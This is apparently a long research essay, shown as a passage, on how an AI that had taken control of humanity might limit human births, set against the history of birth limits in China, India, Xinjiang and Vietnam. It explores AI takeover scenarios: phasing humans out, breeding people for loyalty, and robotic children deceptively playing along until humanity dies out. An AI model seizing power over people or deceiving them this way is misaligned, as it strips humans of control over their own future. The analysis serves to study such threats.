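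A. Nobody also suggests suppressing the wish for children with drugs or genetic changes. People would not miss what they had lost, but the treatment might damage the problem-solving ability for which the AI kept them, and might not remain stable over many generations. Another suggestion is to make all children with artificial wombs and present reproduction as a technical process, separate from family. The AI could then produce exactly as many people as it wanted, with no refusals. A. Nobody worries that people without families might find life meaningless, which would undermine the contentment that keeps them cooperative.

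### Phasing people out

An AI that planned to eventually end the human population could rely mostly on incentives. In Tegmark's "Descendants" scenario, AIs offer every human an adorable robotic child with superb social skills, who learns from its parents and adopts their values. A worldwide one-child policy phases humans out, but the AIs treat them so well that they consider themselves the luckiest generation ever.

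Limiting couples to one child would take about a thousand years to end humanity, because each generation would be half the size of the last and eight billion people would need about 33 generations to shrink to one. An AI willing to take longer wouldn't need the policy, and Tegmark says it may be redundant. Falling birth rates might be enough if the AIs ended poverty and let everyone live full and inspiring lives. Extinction would come much faster if entertainment became so good that almost nobody bothered to have children.

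The forum post *A gentle apocalypse* describes a similar scenario, in which humans are probably no longer useful to anyone, even each other, in most of the world, and "peacefully and happily die off". One commenter imagined a novel based on this future in which some tribes make reproduction the most important part of their lives. If the selection argument about large families is right, those tribes would make this plan fail, and the AI would have to let them grow or stop relying on incentives.

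Nobody in these scenarios has to go without a child. People make their own decisions, but the AI has arranged the options. Tegmark asks whether the robotic children might only be playing along until the last humans died happy, after which the AIs could do whatever they liked. A couple choosing between a human child and a charming robotic one could not check whether this was true.

### A fixed allotment

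A keeper could also give humans a fixed allotment of resources and let them decide how many children to have. Every additional person would then reduce the average share. An allotment of 82 trillion watts would give today's 8.2 billion people 10 kilowatts each. If the population grew by 1% a year, the average share would fall to 5 kilowatts after 70 years and to about today's world average power use after 140. After 460 years it would be 100 watts, enough only for a body's own needs. Long before that, people would have to limit their numbers or accept poverty.

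How well this worked would depend on how people divided the allotment among themselves. If everyone received an equal share of the total, a couple who had a tenth child would bear almost none of the loss, because it would be spread across billions of people. Hardin made this argument about welfare states in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) and concluded that people would have to agree to coerce one another. If each family had its own share to pass on, parents with many children would reduce only their descendants' shares. A couple with four children would leave each child half of what a parent had, and if every couple in the family did the same, the shares would fall to 1/32 of the original after five generations.

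Many past farming societies lived with something like an allotment, because they could not easily get more land. According to the Penn Museum's *Social Implications of Population Control*, they limited their numbers through customs, values and economic incentives, and the customs that developed without planning harmed people. In parts of medieval England, one son inherited the whole farm, and his brothers and sisters often had to leave or stay unmarried. A family under an AI's allotment could do the same to its younger children.

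An allotment would therefore not guarantee reproductive freedom, since a human government could impose a quota as strict as any the AI would have chosen. But people could change their government's quota, or give up other things to have more children, which they could not do under a cap set by the AI.

The arrangement also requires an AI that will tolerate poverty. If people multiplied until they were hungry, an AI that cared about their welfare might give them more, in which case the allotment would not be fixed, or stop them from having more children, which would be a cap. An AI that only wanted to limit the resources it gave them could let them go hungry. A larger allotment would delay this problem, and one the size of a star would probably delay it for thousands of years.

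Vladimir Nesov's essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* gives the most direct case for an arrangement like this, although it doesn't mention births. Nesov expects the only lasting restriction on humans to be a limit on their total resources, because good medicine and most freedoms would use almost none of the AI's. He also argues that a world run by a superintelligence need not be coercive. People's bodies obey the laws of physics, yet physics doesn't override their decisions, and an AI could likewise set the conditions in which people live and let them make their own decisions.

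If he is right, people could have children until they approached the limit of their resources. Their numbers would fall only in the extremely distant future, as the stars burn out and the energy left to humans runs down, "forcing cessation or shrinking".

In the comments, Nesov gives rough odds of 20% for extinction, 2% for humanity gaining a significant part of the reachable universe, and 1% for outcomes in which something pushes humanity's future away from what people would want with the resources they have. That leaves about 77% for a future with limited resources but otherwise good lives. A birth limit that people opposed and that their resources didn't require would fall within his 1%. These are one person's guesses, and they depend on the AI caring about how humans fare, not just whether they exist. Another commenter thought the balance was very fragile, because humans would die out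 if the AI valued them slightly less, and it would share real power with them if it valued them slightly more.

### Permission as breeding

An AI that decided who could have children would also change what people were like, even if it didn't mean to. The equation that Collins and Page applied to family size works for any trait that children partly inherit. Suppose the AI allowed only the more loyal half of the population to have children, and let each of those couples have four to keep the population constant. If loyalty follows a bell curve, the top half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean. With a heritability of 0.3, their children would be 0.24 standard deviations more loyal than the last generation. After ten generations, or about 300 years, the gain would be 2.4 standard deviations, and the average person would be more loyal than 99% of the original population. This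 assumes that heritability and the amount of variation stay the same, and that the AI can measure loyalty accurately.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes in Siberia for tameness alone in 1959. His colleague Lyudmila Trut reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that the team usually let at most 5% of the males and about 20% of the females breed. The tamest group, which sought out people and licked them like dogs, made up 18% of the cubs by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. Kathryn Lord and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the founding animals came from fur farms where people may already have bred foxes for tameness, so the change from wild animals was probably slower than it seemed.

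A. Nobody expects an AI to shape people's culture rather than engineer their genes for obedience, but rewarding loyalty with permission to have children would make the same genetic change more slowly. A. Nobody asked a commenter, who hoped that living alongside an AI might transform humans, whether people under close enough control would be "transformed, or domesticated". That exchange was about surveillance, but the comparison with domestic animals would be almost literal if the AI chose who could have children.

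Rules with other purposes would also select for inherited traits. A market in licences to have children would favour traits that helped people afford one, along with a strong wish for children. A lottery open to everyone would be nearly neutral, except that people who didn't want children wouldn't enter. An equal quota of two children per couple would limit selection, but traits that made people likely to remain childless would still be selected against. Incentives to remain childless would work best on people who cared least about having children, so each generation would come mostly from people who cared more.

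## What happened when governments limited births?

Several governments have limited how many children people could have. They enforced the limits with officials, clinics and fines, whereas an AI would use machines. These cases show how people respond to such limits and how much the governments' weaknesses affected the results.

### China's limits

China began enforcing birth limits about a decade before its one-child policy. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes a 1970s campaign with the slogan "later, longer, fewer". Women had to wait until 25 to marry in cities and 23 in the countryside. Couples had to leave at least four years between births, and could have at most two children in cities or three in rural areas. Birth planning workers in every village and workplace recorded each woman's pregnancies, contraception and even menstrual cycles.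 Some factories had quotas for babies as well as goods, and officials harassed women who conceived without permission until they agreed to an abortion. Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to 2.7 or 2.8 by the end of the decade.

China's leaders wanted fertility to fall further. The country already had almost a billion people, and a small group led by Song Jian, a rocket scientist with access to computers and good political connections, concluded that its best population by about 2080 would be 700 million or fewer. Reaching that number would require a fertility rate closer to one than two. Whyte and his colleagues call this reasoning pseudo-scientific, but it gave the leadership a justification. Several provinces began restricting couples to one child in late 1979, according to *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* (2025), and in September 1980 an open letter to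 members of the Communist Party and its youth league announced the one-child policy nationally.

China's one-child policy always had exceptions. Ethnic minorities had looser rules, and two only children who married each other could have two children. From 1984, most rural couples could have a second child if their first was a girl. If everybody had obeyed the local rules of the late 1990s, nearly two-thirds of the population would have had just one child.

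Enforcement was harshest in 1983, when doctors in China performed 20.7 million sterilisations and 14.4 million abortions and fitted 17.8 million women with intrauterine devices (IUDs). Yet fertility fluctuated for most of the 1980s without falling much. The government had made it easier to marry young, and the average age at first marriage dropped by about two years. Goodkind (2017) points out in *The Astonishing Population Averted by China's Birth Restrictions* that the government was also breaking up the collective farms, which weakened the officials who monitored rural families. The exemption for rural parents of girls came in 1984, because a strict one-child limit had proved so hard to enforce in the countryside.

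In 1991 the government tightened its control over local officials. Leaders who missed their birth targets could lose a promotion or their job, however well the local economy was doing. Fines for an unauthorised child rose to two or three times the average annual salary in many provinces, and families typically paid them off over 7 or 14 years. The film director Zhang Yimou paid a fine of more than $1.2 million. Fertility fell from 2.2 children per woman in 1990 to about 1.6 in 2000, according to Goodkind's figures.

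### Hidden children and missing girls

Many families broke the rules and hid the births. Officials often refused to register unauthorised children, who then had trouble going to school or using other public services. China's 2010 census found about 13 million people without household registration, though not all of them were unauthorised births. Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy (2016) compared the number of children recorded as born in 1990 with the number of 20-year-olds in the 2010 census and found about 4 million more in the later count. They concluded that village officials had tacitly colluded with parents because the officials had to go on living beside them.

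Other families went to Hong Kong, where mainland Chinese women had about 44,000 babies in 2011, nearly half of all births there. Many of these women also wanted Hong Kong residency for the child. Some parents gave unauthorised children to relatives or neighbours until the 1991 rules penalised the adopters as heavily as the parents. Goodkind reports that some parents then abandoned children, usually daughters, and that foreigners later adopted 120,000 children from state orphanages.

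Many parents who could have only one or two children wanted a son, and ultrasound scans let them abort girls. Around 105 or 106 boys are normally born for every 100 girls. In the figures Goodkind uses, China's ratio rose from 107 in 1980 to 110 in 1990 and nearly 117 in 2010, then fell to 114 in 2015. Avraham Ebenstein (2010) found that the ratio was higher where fines were heavier, which suggests that the limits contributed. They can't be the only cause, because South Korea reached about 116 in 1990 with no limit on births. Goodkind has argued that researchers blame the policy too readily.

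An AI that controlled medical care could prevent sex selection, but it couldn't as easily remove the pressure behind it, because a limit on the number of children makes parents care more about which child they get.

### Only children and their parents

Chinese newspapers voiced concern that the one-child policy was producing a generation of spoilt "little emperors". Cameron, Erkal and colleagues (*Little Emperors*, 2011) tested whether growing up without siblings had changed people. They recruited 421 adults in Beijing who were born in 1975, 1978, 1980 or 1983, shortly before or after the policy began. Comparing only children with others regardless of birth year would have been misleading, because parents who chose to have one child before the policy probably differed from those who wanted more.

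Being born after the policy began raised a person's chance of being an only child by about 43 percentage points. If the policy affected these people only by depriving them of siblings, dividing the difference between the older and younger groups by 0.43 gives the effect of being an only child.

In one game, each player received 100 yuan and could send any part of it to an anonymous partner. The researchers tripled the money sent, and the partner decided how much to return. People born under the policy sent 7 yuan less, which implies that people who were only children because of the policy sent about 16 yuan less (7 ÷ 0.43). They also returned a share about 11 percentage points smaller. They staked 19 percentage points less of their money on a gamble that, on average, returned more than the stake, and they were 20 percentage points less likely to choose to be paid by competing with another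 player. The competition result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for caution about risk. The researchers found no significant difference in a game that measured altruism.

The published version appeared in *Science* in 2013. Monash University's *The effects of China's One Child Policy on its children* also reports that frequent contact with cousins or other children at childcare did not make up for the lack of siblings.

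The experiment's main weakness is that everyone born under the policy was also younger than everyone born before it. Cameron and colleagues found no sign that age mattered within either group, and the results were in the same direction when they compared only people born in 1978 and 1980, though some lost statistical significance. The volunteers were also better educated than other Beijing residents of their age, and earlier studies of Chinese children found few consistent differences between only children and those with siblings. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect a generation without siblings to be more cautious and less trusting, but it is too small to show how large the change would be.

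In China, parents who lose their only child after they can no longer have another are called *shidu* parents. *The mediating effect of social support* cites a survey, published in 2013, of more than 1,500 such families in 14 provinces. More than half had incomes below the local standard of living, over 60% had chronic illnesses, and nearly half suffered from depression.

Estimates of how many Chinese parents have lost their only child differ widely. *Factors associated with the depression status of Chinese parents* cites more than a million families in 2012 and projects 4.5 million by 2050, while *Prevalence of prolonged grief disorder and its symptoms in Chinese parents* cites a projection of up to 8 million parents by 2030. The roughly 76,000 new cases a year given in *An investigation of physical and mental health consequences among Chinese parents* would add only 1.4 million families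 between 2012 and 2030. The yearly number should rise as only children reach middle age, but probably not fast enough for the total to reach 8 million parents by 2030.

Under a limit that leaves most parents with one child, some will lose that child to an accident or illness, even if enforcement isn't cruel. An AI could make such deaths rare by keeping young people safe, and it could let bereaved parents have another child by preserving their fertility.

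### How many births did China prevent?

Chinese officials have long said that their policies prevented 400 million births. Whyte, Wang and Cai traced the number to a study that the government's birth planning commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The researchers drew a straight line through China's birth rates from 1950 to 1970 and extended it. The projection implied that China would still have had 28 births per thousand people in 1998 without any limits. The gap between the projected and actual rates added up to 338 million births since 1970. Officials later raised the total to 400 million and moved the starting date to 1980, so that the one-child policy received all the credit.

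Whyte and his colleagues argued that the projection behind China's claim of 400 million averted births was unrealistic. They pointed to 16 countries, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea, whose birth rates had been close to China's in 1970. By 1998 these countries averaged 22 births per thousand people, without compulsory limits. At least 70% of China's fall in fertility also came before the one-child policy. They concluded that economic growth caused most of the further decline, and called the claim of 400 million "entirely bogus".

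Because they didn't calculate an alternative, Goodkind projected what China's population would have been if its fertility had followed the average of the same 16 countries, or had followed Vietnam's. Vietnam resembles China in culture and politics and had a milder two-child rule.

| Year | China | Vietnam's path | Average of the 16 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1980 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
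| 1990 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 2000 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 2015 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The table gives children per woman, with Vietnam's figures shifted by three years to start at China's level. By 2015, China would have had 360 million more people if its fertility had followed Vietnam's, and 520 million more if it had followed that of the 16 countries. These totals include the children that people who were never born would have had, so they keep growing for decades after the limits end.

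Goodkind's total for all the limits since 1970 seems reasonable, because it rests on a comparison his opponents chose. The share he gives to the one-child policy is harder to defend. He calculated that the earlier campaign had prevented 73 million people from existing by 1980, and that these people and their descendants would have numbered about 120 million in 2015. He credited the one-child policy with the remaining 400 million. This assumes that without the policy, Chinese fertility would have returned to the level of the 16 countries. That level was 4.6 children per woman in 1980, more than twice China's actual rate.

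Goodkind gives reasons to expect some rebound in births. Couples wanted the children they had postponed in the 1970s, and families who farmed their own land wanted more hands. But a government that dropped the one-child policy could have kept the rules of the 1970s, as some Chinese scholars proposed at the time. Goodkind also concludes that under the post-1990 rules, women had half a child fewer than they would otherwise have had. China had about 18 million births a year between 1991 and 2015, at roughly 1.6 children per woman. Another half a child each would have meant about 140 million more births, not counting the next generation. That is much closer to Wang and Cai's estimate that the one-child policy prevented about 100 million births.

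The two sides also disagree about why fertility fell so low. Whyte and his colleagues note that China's neighbours reached similar levels through economic growth and voluntary family planning. Goodkind replies that those neighbours were far richer when they did. China's fertility fell to 1.5 when its average income was about 2,900 dollars, adjusted for prices, while Taiwan's fell to 1.5 when its average income was more than 27,000. He argues that the limits brought China to very low fertility two or three decades earlier than it would otherwise have got there.

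In *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, Gietel-Basten and colleagues (2019) compared China with an artificial China built statistically from a weighted mixture of other countries. They found that the campaign of the 1970s had greatly reduced fertility but the one-child policy had added little. In a formal comment on the paper, Goodkind objected that the method still depended on subjective choices. No method can avoid this entirely, since nobody can observe China without birth limits.

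Both sides accept that coercion was the main reason Chinese fertility halved in the 1970s. China was then a poor country with paper records and basic clinics, so an AI would not need advanced technology to force a similar decline.

### After the limits ended

From late 2013, China let couples have a second child if either partner was an only child, and at the start of 2016 it replaced the one-child rule with a two-child limit. As Golley observes in *Population and the Economy*, this did not end population control. In 2021 the government raised the limit to three children and abolished the fines for extra births.

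Few couples took advantage of the change. *The effect of gradually lifting the two-child policy on demographic changes* compares China with a weighted mixture of other places and finds that between 2011 and 2020 China's birth rate was higher by 1.16 per thousand people, or about 1.6 million births a year, though the gain shrank over time. Recorded births then fell from 14.7 million in 2019 (BOFIT, a Bank of Finland research institute, *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year*, 2026) to 9.02 million in 2023. They rose to 9.54 million in 2024, which was mostly the Year of the Dragon, considered lucky for births by many Chinese people. In 2025 there were 7.92 million births (Global Times, *China records 7.92 million births in 2025*, 2026) and 11.31 million deaths. That is about half as many births as in 2006, when the one-child policy's lowest yearly figure of about 15.8 million was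 recorded, although there are now fewer women of childbearing age.

Goodkind suggests that harsh enforcement in China changed what parents wanted, so that after two decades of fines one child seemed normal and the rules were no longer needed. This might be true, but fertility is even lower in South Korea, where nobody was fined for having children. The evidence can't separate a lasting effect of coercion from the effects of modern life in East Asia. If limits do change people's wishes, an AI could enforce a cap for a generation or two and then find that few people wanted to exceed it.

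### India's Emergency

In June 1975 India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency that suspended civil liberties. Her government soon turned to sterilisation, which her son Sanjay promoted although he held no government office. In April 1976 it allowed the states to pass compulsory sterilisation laws and made 8% of the aid for their development plans depend on their family planning results. Maharashtra's legislature passed a bill to sterilise parents with three or more children, but the president never approved it, so it never became law.

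During India's Emergency, the government set national sterilisation targets of about 2.5 million in the first year and 4.3 million in the second, according to the Shah Commission, which the next government set up to investigate the period. Clinics carried out 2.6 million and then 8.1 million, and about three-quarters of the second year's operations were vasectomies. Teachers and other public employees had to bring in a certain number of people for sterilisation or lose their pay. Officials made sterilisation a condition of loans, licences and plots of land. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar, in Haryana, and took several hundred men away to be sterilised. The commission recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations and more than 500 complaints that unmarried people had been sterilised.

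People resisted more openly than in China. Villagers fled into the fields when sterilisation teams arrived, and in October 1976 police shot protesters in the northern town of Muzaffarnagar. Gandhi then called an election for March 1977, and her Congress party fell from the 352 seats it had won in 1971 to 154. It lost every seat in the northern states of Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, including Gandhi's own. In the south, where the sterilisation campaign was milder, the party did well, winning 41 of the 42 seats in Andhra Pradesh.

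This pattern suggests that sterilisation cost Gandhi many votes, but her government had also jailed more than 100,000 people without trial, censored the press and demolished slums. Sterilisations dropped below a million in the year after the election. Voters returned her to power in January 1980, but she didn't revive the campaign.

The Emergency caused less demographic change than the number of sterilizations suggests. Many of the men sterilized were older or already had several children, so they might have had few more anyway. India's fertility kept declining slowly, at about the same pace as before. China had instead controlled when people married and how long they waited between births, which affects every couple from the start.

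### Xinjiang

Xinjiang is the region in western China where most Uyghurs live, along with other mainly Muslim peoples. Minority couples there had long been allowed more children than Han Chinese couples. In 2017, as the authorities were detaining large numbers of Muslims in camps, the regional government gave everyone the same limit, two children in cities and three in the countryside, and began to enforce it strictly. Official figures show that the region's birth rate fell by almost half, from 15.9 per thousand people in 2017 to 8.1 in 2019, while the national rate fell by about a sixth.

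In a 2020 report for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, the German anthropologist Adrian Zenz used government statistics and planning documents to show that population growth in Xinjiang's two largest Uyghur prefectures had fallen by 84% between 2015 and 2018. Two counties planned to sterilise 14% and 34% of married women of childbearing age in 2019. Zenz also calculated that Xinjiang, with 1.8% of China's population, accounted for 80% of the country's net increase in IUDs (insertions minus removals) in 2018. Chinese officials replied that the region accounted for only 8.7% of all insertions. Both figures can be true, because women elsewhere were having many IUDs removed, and even 8.7% is nearly five times the region's share of the population.

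A 2021 Australian Strategic Policy Institute report by Nathan Ruser and James Leibold showed that birth rates in Xinjiang fell most in counties where Uyghurs and other minorities were most concentrated. Where these groups made up at least 90% of the population, the birth rate fell by an average of 56.5% in a single year, from 2017 to 2018.

In August 2022 the UN human rights office published its own assessment. It noted that Xinjiang had 243 sterilisations per 100,000 people in 2018, compared with 32 in China as a whole. Some of the former residents it interviewed described forced abortions and forced IUD insertions. The office found "credible indications" that coercive birth control had violated people's reproductive rights. Governments and lawyers disagree about whether this was genocide, and the office did not say.

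China's government denies any coercion aimed at Uyghurs. It says that it enforces the law equally for all ethnic groups, that women are marrying later and are better educated, and that Islamic extremism no longer stops them from using contraception. It also notes that Xinjiang's Uyghur population grew from 10.0 million in 2010 to 11.6 million in 2020. Most of that growth came before 2017, however, so it doesn't contradict a collapse in births afterwards. Later marriage and better education also don't usually halve a birth rate in two years. The birth figures are the government's own, so the dispute is over what caused the fall, and coercion best explains why it happened so quickly and where it did.

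Xinjiang is the closest example of how an AI might enforce a birth limit on people it kept. The authorities combined birth limits with cameras, checkpoints, home visits and the threat of detention. Births fell faster than they had in most of China during the 1970s, and no large uprising followed.

### Limits with less force

Vietnam introduced a two-child rule in 1988. Goodkind puts its usual fines at two to seven months of income, compared with two to seven years in China. Fertility dropped to about two children per woman and stayed there for roughly two decades, then fell to 1.91 in 2024. In June 2025 the standing committee of the National Assembly repealed the limit, and couples may now decide how many children to have and when. The government had begun to worry about an ageing population and a future shortage of workers.

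The economist Amartya Sen argued that even mild coercion is unnecessary. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he compared China with Kerala, a state in southern India with about 30 million people. Kerala relied on voluntary family planning and had educated girls for generations, and its women were more literate than those of any Chinese province. Between 1979 and 1991, China's fertility rate fell from 2.8 to 2.0, while Kerala's fell from 3.0 to 1.8 and neighbouring Tamil Nadu's from 3.5 to 2.2. The northern Indian states that had used more heavy-handed methods still had fertility rates above four.

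Goodkind objects that Kerala was unusually well educated for India, so it makes a poor stand-in for what China would have done without limits. When he applied the fertility of India as a whole to China, he got 940 million more people by 2015, though he considers this too high because India was less educated than China. Sen's comparison still shows that a society can reach low fertility quickly without force, but not that every society would, or how soon a poor one with few schools could.

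From the 1980s, China's government let Yicheng, a county in Shanxi province, keep a two-child limit with late marriage and long gaps between births. Fertility there stayed low, which critics of the one-child policy took as proof that the policy was unnecessary. Yan Wei and Li Zhang later found that Yicheng's officials had also used a great deal of coercion, and that the county's birth rate had been below the provincial average since the 1940s.

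An AI that wanted fewer people could probably use Sen's method instead of a ban, unless it wanted an exact population size or some groups kept having large families no matter what they were offered.

### Do birth limits provoke rebellion?

A. Nobody writes that attempts to control reproduction "have consistently provoked widespread discontent, social instability, or outright rebellion", and gives forced sterilisation, eugenics and China's one-child policy as examples. The essay cites this record as a reason to think that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to enforce a birth limit on humans.

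The claim combines discontent, social instability and revolt, which differ greatly. Discontent is easy to find in all these cases. There was social instability in India in 1976 and in some parts of China. In May 2007, for example, thousands of people in Bobai county in Guangxi attacked government offices after officials seized property from families who hadn't paid their fines. But China's limits lasted more than 40 years and affected hundreds of millions of couples without causing a national revolt. The Party remained in power throughout, and it relaxed the rules mainly because the population was ageing.

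Under eugenics programmes, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000. Neither programme caused an uprising. Most of the victims were poor, disabled or living in institutions, and the rest of society either approved or ignored what was happening. An AI could likewise face little resistance if it restricted a few people at a time.

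India is the strongest evidence that public anger can stop a government from limiting births, but even there the government fell because of an election. Indira Gandhi called it herself and accepted the result. Under a ruler that held no elections, people would have had to resist in some other way, and Xinjiang suggests that surveillance and detention can prevent that.

The essay also says that birth control by the state erodes trust, a claim with better evidence. Charlotte Pelras and Andréa Renk (2023) found that Indian children today are less likely to be fully vaccinated in places that had more sterilisations during the Emergency. This distrust might matter to an AI that relied on people to repair it, but it would matter far less to one that needed nothing from them.

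Nobody knows how people would respond to a birth limit they believed was permanent. They might resent it more with each generation, or they might stop thinking of it as a limit. These cases are limited evidence about this because the longest lasted about four decades and people had reasons to expect an end. The open letter of 1980 told Chinese families that a different policy could be adopted after about 30 years, once population growth had eased.

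### How would an AI differ from a government?

Governments had to enforce their limits through officials whose interests differed from their own. Village officials in China hid births for their neighbours or took bribes, and Beijing lowered fertility in the 1990s partly by threatening their careers. In India, the same kind of pressure led officials to sterilise people who had no children in order to meet their targets. An AI's limits would be much harder to evade if it enforced them with its own machines, but it would have no reason to force unmarried men to be sterilised to meet a target.

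Governments couldn't see everything, so people avoided the limits by hiding pregnancies, moving in with relatives, crossing borders or registering children years late. If the AI made people infertile by default, it would prevent unauthorised pregnancies, along with the fines, forced abortions and unregistered children that caused much of the suffering in China. There would also be no foreign country to flee to, and no outside government or newspaper to publicise abuses.

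The need for workers eventually gave China and Vietnam a reason to reverse their policies. China's population aged 16 to 59 fell by 6.6 million in 2025, according to BOFIT. *China's population falls for fourth straight year* (Miao, 2026) reports that the government is now trying to encourage births, such as through childcare subsidies. An AI with robots would not need a growing workforce or young people to pay for pensions. Even one that kept humans as caretakers would need only a fixed number of them.

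Reversal was slow even under strong pressure. Chinese scholars began campaigning against the one-child rule around 2001, but the government did not abandon it until 2015. An AI's cap might have no comparable way to end. Indian voters removed a government, and Chinese leaders changed their minds when the economic arguments changed. People under an AI would have no vote, and those arguments would not apply, so they could only hope that the AI cared about what they wanted.

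Song Jian's group helped convince China's leaders that the country faced disaster without a one-child limit, partly by projecting more than 3 billion people by 2050 if fertility stayed at three children per woman. A superintelligence would probably make better forecasts and be more likely to notice that fertility was already falling. If it capped births, it would more likely do so because it wanted a cap than because it had made a similar mistake.

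## What would a permanent cap do to families?

A birth limit affects more people than the couples it restricts, because one couple's children are other people's siblings, cousins and nieces. China's limits lasted about four decades, so many people who lived under them still had aunts, uncles and cousins from earlier, larger families. Under a permanent cap, people would eventually have no living relatives from those larger families.

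### How many relatives would people have?

If every couple has n children, each child has n − 1 siblings. Each of the child's parents also has n − 1 siblings, so the child has 2(n − 1) aunts and uncles by blood. Each aunt or uncle has n children, so the child has 2n(n − 1) first cousins. The table gives the results of this arithmetic. Its last column shows the number of living relatives a 65-year-old woman has, assuming that everyone has children at about 30 and dies at 80. By then her parents, aunts and uncles have died, so the total includes only her siblings, cousins, nieces, nephews, children and grandchildren.

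| Children per couple | Siblings | Aunts and uncles | First cousins | Living relatives at 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 32 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 24 | 59 |

No population can stay in the first row, because with one child per couple it would halve every generation. One-child families would be the norm only while an AI was shrinking the human population. Once couples could have two children again, their children would have siblings, and their grandchildren would have aunts, uncles and cousins.

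The way an AI shared out births would also affect how many relatives people had. Suppose it used a lottery that couples could win any number of times, and they won twice on average. Most children would then grow up in the larger families. The average child would have two siblings, four aunts and uncles, and eight cousins, twice as many of each as under a quota of two children per couple. But some couples would never win, and they would have no descendants.

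Families are already shrinking without a cap. *Projections of human kinship for all countries* (Alburez-Gutierrez, Williams and Caswell, 2023) uses the UN's projections of births and deaths to calculate how many living relatives people will have. Worldwide, a 65-year-old woman had 41 on average in 1950 and will have about 25 in 2095, with an 80% chance that the figure lies between 19 and 35. In Zimbabwe the number falls from 82 to 24, and in Italy from 18 to 13. An equal two-child rule would therefore give everyone about as many relatives as an Italian woman is likely to have in 2095. People in Africa would lose the most relatives, because the projection there for 2095 is still 36.

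In China, a newborn girl had about 11 cousins in 1950 and is projected to have about one in 2095. If every couple had two children under a two-child cap, a girl would eventually have four cousins, perhaps two of them born before her. Such a cap would therefore allow larger families than China is likely to have without one. The projections leave out migration and relatives by marriage, and they depend on UN fertility figures that already look too high.

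### What do children mean to people?

For *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (2021), Pew Research Center asked nearly 19,000 adults in 17 rich economies to describe in their own words what they found meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying in their lives. Family was the most common answer everywhere except South Korea, Spain and Taiwan, and in the median country 38% mentioned it. In Greece, 20% mentioned family and nothing else. Pew counted all relatives together, so these figures don't show how much people value having children. But people aged 30 to 49, who are the most likely to have children at home, mentioned family most often in most places. In Australia, 70% of them did, compared with fewer than half of people under 30 or over 64.

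Studies that compare parents with other people find smaller differences than these answers might suggest. Hudde and Jacob (2025, *Parenthood in Europe*) analysed survey answers from more than 43,000 people in 30 countries. People with children at home reported more meaning in life in every social group and region. They weren't consistently more satisfied with their lives, and some parents in difficult circumstances were less satisfied than people without children, especially women with a low income or little education, according to the University of Cologne, where both researchers work. In the Nordic countries, parents reported more meaning and more satisfaction.

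Apostolou, Sullman and colleagues (2026) studied 5,556 volunteers in 10 countries for *Is Parenthood Contributing to Emotional Wellbeing?* On average, parents rated their happiness at 6.8 out of 10 and non-parents rated theirs at 6.2. After the researchers adjusted for age, sex and whether people had a partner, the gap fell to 0.3, which could be due to chance. Parents still reported slightly more meaning in life, and the difference was larger for women. The volunteers were not a random sample, so the averages may not represent those countries.

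An AI that judged its cap by reported happiness might underestimate the harm of childlessness if it relied on such studies. The Nordic result is a reason to think so. Parents there have generous leave, cheap childcare and less fear of poverty, and a rich AI could give every parent far more help than that. If the hardships of raising children hide some of the benefits today, people under such an AI would lose more by not having children than today's averages imply.

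### Being childless and being refused

These studies also mix people who never wanted children with people who wanted them and could not have them. In another context, Sen contrasted a person who fasts with a person who starves. Both go without food, but only the one who fasts could have eaten. A cap would put people who wanted children in the position of the person who starves.

People who don't want children seem to do well without them. Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal (2021) surveyed 981 adults in Michigan and found that those who had chosen not to have children were about as satisfied with their lives as parents. They also found no difference for people who had wanted children but never had them, though that group was small.

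*Study: Parenthood goals in youth linked to later life happiness* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a longer German study. Laura Buchinger and colleagues matched 281 parents with 281 similar people who never had children, and tracked both groups from early adulthood to middle age. The two groups ended up with similar wellbeing. But people who had strongly wanted children in their twenties and never had them became less satisfied and had worse mental health by middle age. Those who gave up the goal became more satisfied with their lives. The researchers could not distinguish people who had chosen to stay childless from those who had been unable to have children, so the wish in early adulthood is only a rough indicator of which group someone belonged to.

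Fertility patients show more clearly what an unfulfilled wish for a child does to people. Nearly half of those who start treatment (45.7%) end it without a baby, according to *Mixed-methods pilot feasibility single-arm trial of Beyond Fertility*. Their grief is intense, and their wellbeing can suffer for up to 20 years. *Outcome of Assisted Reproductive Technology (ART) and Subsequent Self-Reported Life Satisfaction* reports that two in three women remember infertility as one of the worst times of their lives, but that the distress rarely amounts to a psychiatric disorder.

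Many people recover from the distress of infertility. *Men report good mental health* (Sydsjö, Vikström and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 292 Swedish men 20 to 23 years after IVF treatment and found that their mental health was good, although some of the men had become fathers. The review *Psychological aspects of infertility* reports that couples who find other goals and have good social contacts usually do well. Women who still long for a child three to five years after failed treatment are more likely to be anxious and depressed.

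Fertility patients want children enough to go through years of treatment, so most people left childless by a cap would probably suffer less than those patients do. But a cap would put more people at risk. Between 77% and 97% of people hope to become parents, according to *Feasibility and acceptability of psychosocial care for unsuccessful fertility treatment*, and a strict cap could stop most of them from having children.

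The AI's rule for deciding who may have children could make it harder for people left childless to recover. Both the German study and the clinical evidence suggest that people do better once they let go of the wish for a child. A yearly lottery or a slow queue would give them a reason to keep hoping. If the AI had also removed the age limit on having children, they would never reach an age when the waiting ended. A final refusal might be easier to live with than a small chance every year, though some of those who kept hoping would eventually have a child.

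Infertile couples usually have no one to blame, whereas couples denied a child under a cap would know that the keeper could let them have one whenever it chose. That might make the loss harder to accept. But most of their friends would be in the same position, so they would be less isolated than childless people are now. No study covers childlessness that is both widely shared and reversible at someone else's choice.

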